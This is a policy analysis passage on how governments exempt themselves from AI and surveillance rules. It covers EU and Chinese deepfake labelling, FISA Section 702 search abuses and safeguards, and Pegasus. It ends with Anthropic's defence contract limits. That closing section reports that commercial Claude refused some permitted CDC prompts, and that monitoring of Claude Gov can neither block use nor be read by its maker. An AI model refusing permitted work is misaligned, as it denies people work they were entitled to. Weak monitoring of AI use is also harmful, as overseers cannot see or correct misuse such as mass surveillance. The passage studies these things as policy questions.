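| 6 November 2026 | AI impersonation of public figures | 3,961 | Over 47,000 | Not given |

The first phase of the 2026 campaign acted against about seven times as many accounts as the 2025 campaign had by June. The CAC may have tried harder, but it also had more AI content to find and a longer list of targets. The figures can't be used to measure selective enforcement because they don't include the number of accounts that broke the rules and kept running.

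The CAC also enforced the rules against large companies. In April 2026 it penalised the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina for failing to label AI content properly, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). All three belong to ByteDance, one of China's biggest private technology companies.

The people running most of the accounts that the CAC describes seem to have wanted money or followers. Some cloned celebrities' voices to sell goods. One group spread a rumour that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease, and others faked disaster scenes or turned classic novels into lurid videos. None of the notices identifies a government body or state media outlet as an offender.

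That is weak evidence of immunity. The September notice gives examples from 23 of more than 49,000 accounts, and the November notice from 14 of 3,961. In both, the CAC replaced part of each account's name with asterisks, so readers can't find out who owned it. State bodies may have owned some of the thousands of accounts that the notices leave out, they may have broken no rules, or the CAC may have spared them. The published record doesn't show which of these is true.

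A joint campaign by the armed forces and the CAC shows more clearly whom enforcement protects. Xinhua's *利用AI制作生成涉军虚假信息，这些账号被通报* (2026) gives the full names of eight accounts, which look like private users' nicknames. Two accounts had posted an AI-made story about a pregnant woman weeping for a husband killed on a military mission. Two more sold a food supplement with a story about a child who grew taller and got into a military academy. Others mocked the defence ministry's spokesperson or showed a fake Chinese war correspondent at the front. Much of this was plainly deceptive and would be hard to defend anywhere. But the military helped decide which jokes about its own spokesperson damaged its image, and Xinhua mentions no independent body taking part in that decision.

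Local authorities do sometimes face consequences. On 31 May 2025 a local government's social media account posted an AI-generated video of Wang Liqun, a well-known professor, giving fitness tips he never gave. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Impersonation of Professor Wang Liqun by Local Government* (2025), the public protested, and the authorities cancelled the account and questioned the staff responsible. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so its details may be unreliable. It mentions no fine. The outcome resembles what Article 68 of the Personal Information Protection Law prescribes for state organs, which is a correction and consequences for individual officials. Thousands of people could see the video and recognise Wang, whereas someone misidentified by an internal police system may never find out about the error.

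## Labelling duties and the state's own synthetic media

EU labelling rules cover both public bodies and companies, with exceptions for certain purposes. A police force that makes a recruitment video with AI must tell viewers if the realistic officers in it are artificial, but it can show a suspect an unlabelled fake video if the law authorises this for a criminal investigation. China's labelling rules make no exception for the state. US federal law has no general labelling duty, so officials there have little need for an exemption.

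### Who must label what in the EU

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 50* of the AI Act, providers, who make systems that generate images, audio, video or text, must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Deployers, the organisations that use such systems professionally, must tell people when they publish a deepfake or certain AI-written texts.

A public authority can be a provider or a deployer. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a ministry that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name is a provider. By the same definition, a ministry with its own image generator would have to mark the pictures it generates.

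The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The guidelines extend "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. The publisher's intentions don't matter. A realistic crowd that AI added to a minister's rally would probably count. The guidelines give a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower as an example that does not. People must be able to see or hear the label without a special tool, so a publisher can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

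These duties began on 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, mentions one narrow exception, for generators already on the market. Their providers had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output, so it is too early to judge how well the hidden marks work. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before August.

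### The exception for fighting crime

Neither the mark nor the label is required where the law authorises the use "to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences". The guidelines give the example of an AI undercover agent. Such an agent would learn little if it had to disclose that it was a machine, so some exception of this kind is hard to avoid.

The guidelines limit the exception. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances of use and protect the rights of third parties, though it need not name the software. The exception depends on the use, so if police also use a system for ordinary publicity, they must label its output in that case. A chatbot through which the public reports crimes must always identify itself as AI. Rules on evidence still apply, so a defence lawyer may learn about a fake that the suspect did not recognise.

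The safeguards for third parties are weaker for deepfakes than the guidelines suggest. Article 50 requires them for undercover chatbots and emotion recognition, but the sentences that exempt police deepfakes don't mention them, so for deepfakes the requirement comes only from the guidelines. A government that wanted to authorise police deepfakes without such safeguards could rely on the wording of Article 50, although it would still have to respect fundamental rights and data protection law.

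The exception also covers public authorities besides the police that the law authorises to fight crime, and it can cover messages to the general public. In one of the Commission's examples, police publish an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat on social media, with no human review and no label. Secrecy can't justify this, because the police want everyone to read the warning. Speed may justify skipping the review, but adding the words "AI-generated" takes no time. Someone deciding whether to run out of a railway station would surely want to know that no human had checked the message. The best defence of leaving out the label is that it might lead people to ignore a real threat, but whether it would depends on how labels affect belief.

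### Text with an editor behind it

Publishers must label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the review to include fact-checking, so a spelling check isn't enough. The publisher loses the exception if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

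Public agencies can use this exception too. For example, a civil protection agency doesn't have to label AI-written safety warnings if one of its officials approves them before they go out, but a weather institute that posts an AI-written storm warning without any review must label it.

State-run news outlets qualify for the labelling exception on the same terms as independent newspapers. The exception depends on whether an editor checked the text and who is responsible for it, not on whether the editor is free of government control. A ministry's press office could probably review its own AI-generated article on a disputed reform and publish it unlabelled. The rationale is that a named, responsible publisher protects readers about as well as a label does. This is fairly convincing for a newspaper that people can sue or stop buying, but less so for an outlet that taxpayers fund and ministers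 supervise.

The editorial exception doesn't cover deepfakes. A state broadcaster that used a lifelike AI newsreader would have to say so even if an editor had checked the script.

### Reposts and contractors

A larger gap is material that officials pass on but did not make. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity don't have to label their deepfakes, even if they post them on social media. The guidelines also exclude anyone who only distributes content someone else created.

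If a government supporter makes a fake picture of an opposition leader taking a bribe and a minister's office reposts it, neither has to label it under Article 50. The generator's hidden mark should still be in the file if it survived the upload, and the largest platforms may have to add a notice under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The leader could also sue under national law. But the minister's followers may see nothing showing that the picture is fake. Companies can use the same gap, though a ministry's repost gives the picture more authority than a shop's would.

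If a ministry instead hires an advertising agency and lets it decide whether and how to use AI, the agency becomes the deployer and must label the result.

Armed forces and intelligence services have the most freedom. The Act's exclusion for defence and national security also covers Article 50, so an army can send enemy troops an unlabelled fake order from their own general. If the company that sold the generator also sells it to civilians, it must still build in the hidden mark, but the Act would not stop the army from removing it.

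### The code of practice and the fines

A code of practice published in June 2026 sets out how to comply, with one section for providers and one for deployers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content* describes the code as voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others must show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). The signatories include a few public bodies, such as Barcelona Provincial Council, Harghita County Council in Romania, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, but no national ministry or police force. Ministries may be labelling their content anyway, but they also have less to gain from signing. A company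 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and an EU institution up to €750,000, while each member state decides on fines for its own authorities.

Labelling should be one of the easier duties to enforce against a government, because an unlabelled video is public, unlike an informal loan of face matching software. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market regulator, but they would still have to persuade the regulator that AI made the video.

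### China's labelling measures

China has required labels for longer. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, according to its *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025).

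Suppose someone uses an app to make a realistic video of a flood. The app must put a conspicuous notice on the opening frame and around the player. It must also write an implicit label into the file's metadata, recording that the content is synthetic, the company whose service made it, and a reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, and audio can carry the short Morse code rhythm for "AI".

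When the user uploads the video, the platform must check the metadata. What it tells viewers depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata contains the label, the platform states that the video is AI-generated.
- If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the video, the platform warns that it may be AI-generated.
- If the user declares nothing but the platform notices a visible label or other traces of AI, it warns that the video is suspected of being AI-generated.

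This system depends heavily on honest users. Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at the CAC, explained in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that the rules don't require platforms to detect AI content, because many lack the means. If a user strips the metadata and doesn't declare that the flood video is AI-generated, it may well appear without any warning.

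Users can also ask for output without a visible label. Article 9 lets the provider agree once its service agreement has made clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep a log for at least six months. A film studio might want this because a notice across the opening frame would spoil the shot. Article 9 lifts only the visible label, so the metadata should still identify the file as synthetic. Anyone who then publishes the content on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

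The measures do not exempt state media or government bodies. The ban on maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels applies to "any organization or individual". A broadcaster that wants unlabelled footage has to make the same Article 9 request as the film studio, and the log would record it.

The measures bind only companies that offer online services and users who publish through those services. A ministry that generates a video with its own internal software is probably not a service provider, so it would not have to label the file when creating it. It must declare the video if it posts it on Douyin, a video platform, but it is less clear whether it must do so on its own website or on ordinary television. A company using its own software would be in the same position.

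The table compares the two sets of rules.

| Case | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers an image generator to the public | Hidden mark | Hidden label, and usually a visible one unless the user asks for none |
| A ministry posts a realistic AI video on a social platform | Visible label | Declaration by the ministry and a label on the platform |
| A state outlet posts AI-written news that an editor has checked | No label | Declaration and label |
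| Police post a deepfake online to deceive a suspect | No label if the law authorises the use | No exception in the measures |
| An official reposts a private person's deepfake | No label under Article 50 | Probably a declaration and label |

On paper, then, China is stricter with its state media than the EU is, so any privilege must lie in enforcement. In May 2026 the CAC announced action against 98,000 "self-media" accounts for faults such as missing AI labels and unsourced news (Asia Business Daily, *98,000 Zimeiti Accounts Sanctioned En Masse*). The unlabelled videos included dogs cooking and primates saving their cubs from crocodiles, according to China Daily. It defines self-media as "non-institutional content providers", so the campaign could not have caught a state broadcaster that left out labels. The campaign therefore doesn't show whether state outlets break the rule.

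Penalties for large companies have been fairly mild. When the CAC acted against three ByteDance apps in April, its measures included inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

Yu reports that in the first four months the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items, while the main social platforms added notices to over 220 million. The second number is much smaller partly because most chatbot answers never leave the chat. Neither number measures how much AI content circulates without a label, and Yu gives no separate figures for official accounts. He also cites a survey in which 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels and 60% found them useful. The secretariat of the committee that issued the technical guidance ran the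 survey, so it had an interest in a good result.

### American law on official fakes

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed OMB to issue guidance on how federal agencies should label and authenticate the digital content they publish. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. M-25-21 is a poor substitute because its safeguards concern significant decisions and so don't cover publicity videos.

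An older rule does cover official communications. Congress routinely bars agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office interprets this as a ban on hiding the government's role. In 2004 and 2005 it found that two agencies had broken the rule by giving television stations ready-made news reports that did not tell viewers who had produced them. But the rule doesn't address whether pictures are real, and an agency that posts a fake photograph on its own official account isn't hiding its role.

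Other American laws target particular kinds of deepfake. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. New York's law on intimate images likewise exempts the lawful and common practices of law enforcement. These exceptions are easy to defend, since police have to handle such images as evidence.

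Many states also restrict deepfakes meant to influence elections, but these laws would not normally cover a fake picture of someone who isn't a candidate. Even a state law with no exception for officials may not bind federal officials, because the Constitution limits the states' power to regulate the federal government. State and local police don't have that protection, so the wording of each state's law matters more for them.

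### What governments have published

In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, without disclosing that somebody had altered it to show her crying. The title of the Associated Press article *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) quotes its reply to critics. David Rand of Cornell University told the Associated Press that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to present it as a joke.

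Unlike a cartoon of a politician, which anyone can tell is a joke, the Armstrong picture looked like an ordinary news photograph, and viewers who had not seen the original had no reason to doubt it. It also showed a real person whom the government was accusing of a crime. She would find it hard to win damages from the government for the false impression, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for many wrongs, excludes claims for libel and slander.

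If a European interior ministry altered an arrest photograph with AI in the same way today, it would have to label the image. The exception for fighting crime would not apply, because publicising an arrest does not detect or prosecute a crime. Calling the picture satire would at most allow a less intrusive label under Article 50, and the European Commission reserves that label for content that is evidently satirical. The normal rule applies to a deepfake that both informs and entertains.

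The guidelines treat a foreign body as a deployer if it foresees that people in the EU will see its deepfake, for example when it posts one on the globally accessible internet. On paper, this would include the White House. A European regulator seems very unlikely to try to fine the White House, but the same interpretation would cover a Chinese state broadcaster with a European audience.

The US Department of Homeland Security has disclosed that it uses video generators from Google and Adobe to make material for the public. This is more than most governments reveal, but someone watching a video of an immigration raid would still need a label on that video to know whether the raid took place.

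Since 2 December, European law has required Google and Adobe to mark the output of any video generator they offer in the EU. If they use the same software for American customers, the department's videos may, as an unintended effect, carry a hidden mark that journalists can check, unless someone has removed it.

Chinese state media have labelled some of their AI content prominently. In April 2025, five months before the labelling measures took effect, the state's international broadcaster, CGTN, released a music video mocking American tariffs with "An AI-Generated Song" in the title. Hunan Economic Television, however, captioned its AI newsreaders as not AI-generated. The caption was false about the faces and voices on the screen, but it may not have been "malicious" in the sense of the measures, since the station meant to vouch for the reporting.

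In May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokeswoman who reads out consular news, and announced from the start that she was artificial. Human staff write her statements. Each video carries a QR code that links to the text on the ministry's website. Viewers can use it to check that a statement is genuine, which protects them from other people's fakes of the spokeswoman in a way that a label alone can't.

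CGTN and the Ukrainian ministry wanted people to know they were using AI, which is partly why their cases are well known. The Armstrong picture became known because people could compare it with the original photograph. A government that invents a whole scene leaves no original to compare it with, so the known cases probably understate how often officials publish unlabelled fakes.

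## How exemptions lead to abuse and what limits it

Exemptions can remove the records, complaints and definitions set outside the agency that would expose abuse. They don't cause abuse by themselves, because an agency can behave well even when no law requires it. Most of the well-documented cases involve ordinary databases and spyware rather than AI, probably because courts and parliaments have had longer to investigate those tools.

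### Searches that leave no record

Nobody can check whether a search was justified if it wasn't recorded. The FBI had this problem with data from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 2008 provision that lets American intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence, reported almost 350,000 targets in 2025 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). The agencies also get any messages that Americans exchanged with those targets. FBI staff can search the bureau's share of the data, which covers about 3% of the targets, for a "US person", meaning an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation. The FBI must record every such search.

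The FBI's main search system had a filter that let staff pick one participant in a target's conversations and read that person's messages. The FBI did not count this as a search, so staff could do it without giving a reason or getting a lawyer's approval, and the system did not log it, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Justice Department lawyers who check the FBI's searches noticed the filter in about August 2024, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. The lawyers thought most uses had probably met the legal standard, since the filter only narrowed a search that someone had already run, but they had no record of its use to confirm this. The FBI later brought the filter back with logging.

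Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a civil liberties group, calls this a systemic violation of the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a dropdown menu whose use the Justice Department only later decided to treat as a search. The blog's account is more convincing about motive, because nothing published suggests that the FBI built the filter to evade the rules. However, the missing log would also have hidden deliberate misuse. An incomplete public list, such as Homeland Security's AI inventory, does less damage because a court or an auditor can still find the internal records.

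### Agencies that define their own purpose

A government that decides for itself what national security means can put almost any tool outside the rules. The EU's Court of Justice has tried to prevent this with a narrower definition. Prabu and Wisniak explain that a government that wants phone companies to keep everyone's data must also point to concrete circumstances that make the threat genuine.

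ECNL, Prabu and Wisniak's organisation, reviewed the court rulings on this subject, and its *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* concludes that governments can easily stretch the definition of national security. Prabu and Wisniak also ask whether rulings about phone and internet data extend to AI. The definition probably applies to AI, and the European Commission's guidelines already use it for the AI Act. The Court's stricter conditions, such as time limits and review by a judge, concern data retention, so a court might not apply them to a face matching program.

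The European Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus showed how little an outside body can do once governments invoke national security. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone, copies its messages and can switch on its microphone. In March 2022 the Parliament set up a committee to investigate EU governments' use of Pegasus and similar spyware. The committee could not make ministers testify. Most governments told it very little, and several cited national security. Poland's government refused to meet the committee's delegation in Warsaw. Spain's government acknowledged spying on 18 supporters of Catalan independence with a judge's approval, although Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had identified at least 65 targets.

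In its 2023 report, the committee nevertheless concluded that the Polish and Hungarian governments had used Pegasus against critics. It relied heavily on journalists, phone forensics and the victims. The Parliament then called for a common EU definition of national security. After Poland changed government, its justice minister disclosed that the security agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of those people may well have been spies or criminals. But a government would have refused to answer the committee whether it was watching a spy or an opposition campaign manager, so its refusal did not show which it was doing.

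An agency can also weaken a standard by interpreting it loosely. The FBI may search Section 702 data only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. According to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), the FBI's lawyers and the Justice Department's national security lawyers often disagreed about basic definitions in the law. In 2021 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, called the FBI's interpretation "unreasonably lenient".

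### Tools that spread to new purposes

Function creep happens when a tool or power spreads beyond the purpose that justified it. In 2015, France allowed its intelligence services to run algorithms over large sets of communications metadata to find possible terrorists. According to Prabu and Wisniak, the authorities later extended the monitoring to websites, messaging apps and web searches, and a 2024 law added an experimental algorithm to look for foreign interference. The parliamentary intelligence committee justified this by calling foreign interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat", a reason that provides no natural date for switching the algorithm off.

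The 2024 French extension is hard to call an abuse because parliament voted for it, even if critics are right that it was unwise. The FBI's use of Section 702 data in local murder cases had no such approval. Eddington (2023) writes in *Time to end the FBI's FISA follies* that between late 2016 and early 2020, one part of the FBI searched the data for people named in local police homicide reports, including victims, relatives and witnesses. He writes that these people had no connection to a hostile foreign power. Once the FBI had the database, an agent could check one more name with very little effort.

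### Contractors and bought data

Agencies can also buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and did not think the ruling applied to purchases. It had allowed its staff to search the American part of that data only five times in two and a half years, but it set its own rules for those searches and no judge approved them.

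Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models could help the Pentagon turn this kind of surveillance on Americans. A broker's file may contain millions of locations linked to device numbers instead of names. An analyst might need days to work out which phone is kept at a particular address overnight and taken to a particular mosque, while a language model could write the necessary code in minutes and compare the results with social media posts. The models therefore remove a practical limit on surveillance, the shortage of analysts, without any change in the law. President Trump's ban on unlawful surveillance does not stop a data purchase that the agency's own lawyers consider legal.

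Patel warns about what the Pentagon could do, and the Defense Intelligence Agency made the purchases it disclosed before it had these models. But purchases leave financial records that auditors can find. Polish state auditors found that the justice ministry had transferred 25 million zloty for Pegasus from a fund meant for crime victims, and their discovery helped expose the programme.

### People who never find out

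People can't complain about surveillance they don't know about. In 2020 Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek financial journalist, asked the country's communications privacy authority whether anyone was tapping his phone. The intelligence service had been tapping it on national security grounds, and stopped on the day he complained. Before the authority answered, parliament barred it from telling people about national security surveillance. Koukakis learned about the tapping in 2022, when journalists published leaked documents. Greece's highest administrative court later ruled that the change in the law was unconstitutional.

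Americans rarely find out about Section 702 searches either. A Techdirt article complains that people have very few ways to discover that the FBI has read their messages. The main way is a criminal trial, because the government must tell defendants if it plans to use evidence from FISA surveillance against them. It gave notice of certain FISA evidence in two criminal cases in 2024 and six in 2025. Many of the people the FBI searched for suffered no harm, and some were potential victims it wanted to warn. But an innocent person whom agents investigate and never charge won't get a notice.

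### What happened to the FBI's searches

Section 702 offers the best measured comparison of an agency's conduct before and after stricter rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court documented 278,000 improper uses of the Section 702 database in an April 2022 opinion, according to McBrien's *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (2023). FBI staff had searched for crime victims, people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court found a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries", as quoted in EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023).

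The table shows how many different search terms for Americans the FBI used each year. Each term, such as an email address, counts once a year, no matter how often staff search for it.

| Year to November | Search terms for US persons | Main rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Staff already had to choose a reason from a menu |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded unless staff opt in; a lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches; staff must write their own reasons |
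| 2022 | 119,383 | Prior approval for searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; a lawyer must approve every batch; staff must give the reason before searching |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Congress requires approval and an audit of every search for a US person |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The participant filter returns with logging |

A change in counting doesn't explain the fall. The FBI began removing duplicates in its 2022 figures, which made the totals smaller, but the table leaves them out of the earlier years too. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article, gives totals that include duplicates, and these fell 94% between 2021 and 2022, from 3.4 million to about 204,000. Without duplicates, the drop was 96%.

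The year 2021 is a misleading baseline, though, because the FBI ran huge batches of searches that year for a single investigation into foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure. The fall from 2020 to 2022 is 86%. The FBI also counts every search in a batch as a search for a US person if even one of them is, so running fewer batches lowers the total by more than the number of Americans involved.

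Most of the early fall came from a change to the software. Until mid-2021, the system searched Section 702 data by default unless staff opted out, which led many to search it without realising. The court compared three-month periods before and after the FBI reversed this setting, and found no other apparent explanation for the "precipitous decline". Justice Department leaders had ordered the change in response to the court's criticism. Oversight therefore seems to have caused this part of the fall, but largely by preventing accidental searches.

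The rules that the FBI introduced in June and September 2023 are a likelier cause of the next big drop than the law that Congress passed on 20 April 2024. The counting year had begun in December, and at the previous year's average pace, the FBI would have used about 22,000 search terms before the law took effect. Its total for the entire year was 5,518, so the pace must have dropped by about three-quarters or more before Congress acted. The FBI ran 33 batches of searches between March and May 2023 but only one between September and November.

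Fear may also have contributed to the fall in searches. Several witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that colleagues worried about the penalties, which they called "FISA jail", or were tired of audits. None of the witnesses who ran searches admitted to being reluctant themselves, and nobody has properly analysed why the numbers fell.

The unlogged filter makes the recent figures less certain. The Brennan Center correctly argues that the true number of searches in 2024 is unknown and probably unknowable. But the uncounted searches would reverse the trend only if staff had moved tens of thousands of searches to the filter, which worked only on conversations involving a foreign target. The FBI now counts use of the filter as a search, which may help explain the rise of about a third in 2025. The FBI's letter to Congress about the rise gave no reason for it, according to The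 Record.

The error rate is better evidence of improvement than the number of searches. Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and below 1% in the year after the 2024 law. In that last year, they reviewed 9,089 searches for US persons, including duplicates, and found that 68 failed. Typing errors caused 37 of these failures, and staff lacked enough facts to justify the search in only 18. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 98.9% for compliance with all the rules.

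These rates come from the Justice Department's own judgements, which the inspector general did not recheck, and they leave out the filter. Even so, the fall from 9.4% to below 1% is hard to dismiss, and the court reached a similar view in 2023.

### Abuse in systems that nobody watches

The main objection to these figures is that the known abuses come from systems that somebody was watching. Two Justice Department offices, a court and several committees of Congress supervise the FBI's searches. The AI Act doesn't assign anyone to look for mistakes when an intelligence service in the EU uses an exempt face matching program. If no scandal emerges, that could be because the program's users behaved properly or because nobody checked.

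The history of Section 702 supports this objection. For several years after 2008, reviewers found no significant problems with the FBI's searches, but from about 2016 they found a growing number. Even in 2023, the court warned that reviewers saw only a fraction of the searches and could have missed serious violations. Poland's 578 Pegasus targets would probably still be secret if the government had won the 2023 election.

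Critics therefore can't use the 278,000 improper searches to estimate how often agencies abuse exempt AI, and a government can't treat a lack of known cases as proof of good behaviour. The FBI figures are useful for the narrower purpose of comparing how the agency behaved under different rules.

### What each safeguard achieves

**Prior authorisation** has good evidence behind it, but most of that evidence concerns approval inside the agency. Between 2019 and 2021, the FBI ran tens of thousands of improper searches in batches. Since September 2023, when the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for every batch, reviewers have found only two batch searches that failed the legal standard. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches about politicians or journalists, and a witness recalled that one deputy director had refused two or three requests. The FBI keeps no record of refusals and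 rejected the inspector general's advice to start one.

Approval by an outside judge has a worse record, because the agency could decide when it needed to ask. From 2018 the FBI had to get a court order before it read the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crimes. By September 2021 it had never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations. In Poland, judges approved surveillance without necessarily knowing that the agencies would use Pegasus. Judges also usually hear only the government's side. The yearly court review of Section 702 must now include outside lawyers who can challenge the government's case, according to a staff report by the PCLOB, the federal privacy oversight board.

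Some requests for approval of sensitive searches waited weeks or months, though FBI staff generally found approval for other searches prompt. In one field office, lawyers approve every search, including searches for foreigners, and they did not find the work unreasonable. Staff can skip approval when someone's life is at risk. The greater worry is that agents now avoid searches they ought to run. The privacy board's staff shared this concern, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). So far the only evidence for it is officials' opinions, and nobody has publicly identified an attack that the FBI missed for this reason.

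**Cleared inspectors with access to registers and files** have exposed the most abuse. Justice Department reviewers found the improper searches and reported them to the court, whose criticism led to new rules. The NSA's inspector general found that the agency had not finished a system for blocking improper searches, according to POGO, a watchdog group. But inspectors also need access to the software. The Justice Department reviewers had no direct access to the FBI's search system and had to rely on watching staff use it.

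Inspectors also need independence and enough staff. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and lost its leader in April 2025. The privacy board, which should have five members, had only one when its staff published their report. Inspection takes up agencies' time, and two offices were checking the same FBI searches. It should pose little risk to secrecy, since the inspectors have security clearances.

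Audit logs make inspection possible, because staff often can't remember why they ran a search months earlier. The inspector general also believes that having to write down a reason probably made staff think before they searched. The earlier menu of ready-made reasons seems to have had much less effect, and the court doubted that it met the requirement.

A log omits any search that falls outside its definition of a search. In March 2026 the court objected to other tools that agencies use to filter Section 702 data, according to a New York Times report quoted by The American Prospect (2026). AI will make this problem harder. If an officer asks a language model one question and it looks up 40 people to answer, a log that records only the question will omit those 40 searches.

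**Delayed publication** lets the public judge an agency after the danger to an operation has passed. The government published the April 2022 opinion 13 months later, in ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2021 FISA Section 702 Certification* (2023). That was in time for Congress's debate on renewing Section 702. A March 2025 opinion took about six months to be published (ODNI, 2025). Both opinions were redacted to protect sources and methods, so publishing them probably did little harm to operations.

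Publication works less well when the government controls the date. Senators had negotiated an agreement to release the March 2026 opinion within 15 days, but the administration missed the deadline, according to Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026). Congress was about to vote on renewing the programme, so members who had not seen the opinion had to rely on press reports.

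**Expiry dates** give legislators a regular chance to demand changes. Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023. That June, after questions from Congress, the FBI introduced penalties for careless searches. When Congress renewed the programme in April 2024, it made many of the FBI's new rules legally binding and ordered the inspector general's review. Congress might have acted without a deadline, but a deadline makes it harder for leaders to postpone a vote.

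In June 2026 a failed vote in the House of Representatives left Section 702 about to lapse for the first time, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. A lapse would have limited immediate effect because the court had already authorised collection until March 2027 and the law lets it continue until then, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The risk is that companies stop handing over data while they challenge the law in court. That could be damaging, since McDaniel reports a government estimate that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702 data.

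Congress also made one of the safeguards temporary. The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for a US person only until 20 April 2026, eleven months before the court's authorisation runs out. The FBI has promised to keep working with the department to review all of these searches, but the department can stop at any time unless Congress extends the requirement.

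## Company terms of use as a limit on security agencies

The White House's safeguards for civilian AI do not cover national security systems. For those systems, the supplier's contract may contain the most specific written limits on how an agency can use a model. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove two such limits from its terms with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The dispute went to two federal courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

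### How a contract limits an agency

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers promise not to do with its models. A government customer can negotiate a looser version. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for defence work had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI attack people without a human decision. The defence department mostly used Claude through the platforms of other companies, which had agreed to the policy.

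A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or run separate software that detects harmful activity and sometimes blocks it. These technical restrictions can stop a use that a usage policy only forbids. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

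Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. Monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department has it. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

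If an analyst on a classified network used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably hear about it only through a leak, a partner company or the analyst's department.

### The department's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Both restrictions applied throughout this period, and the department did not identify them as a security risk.

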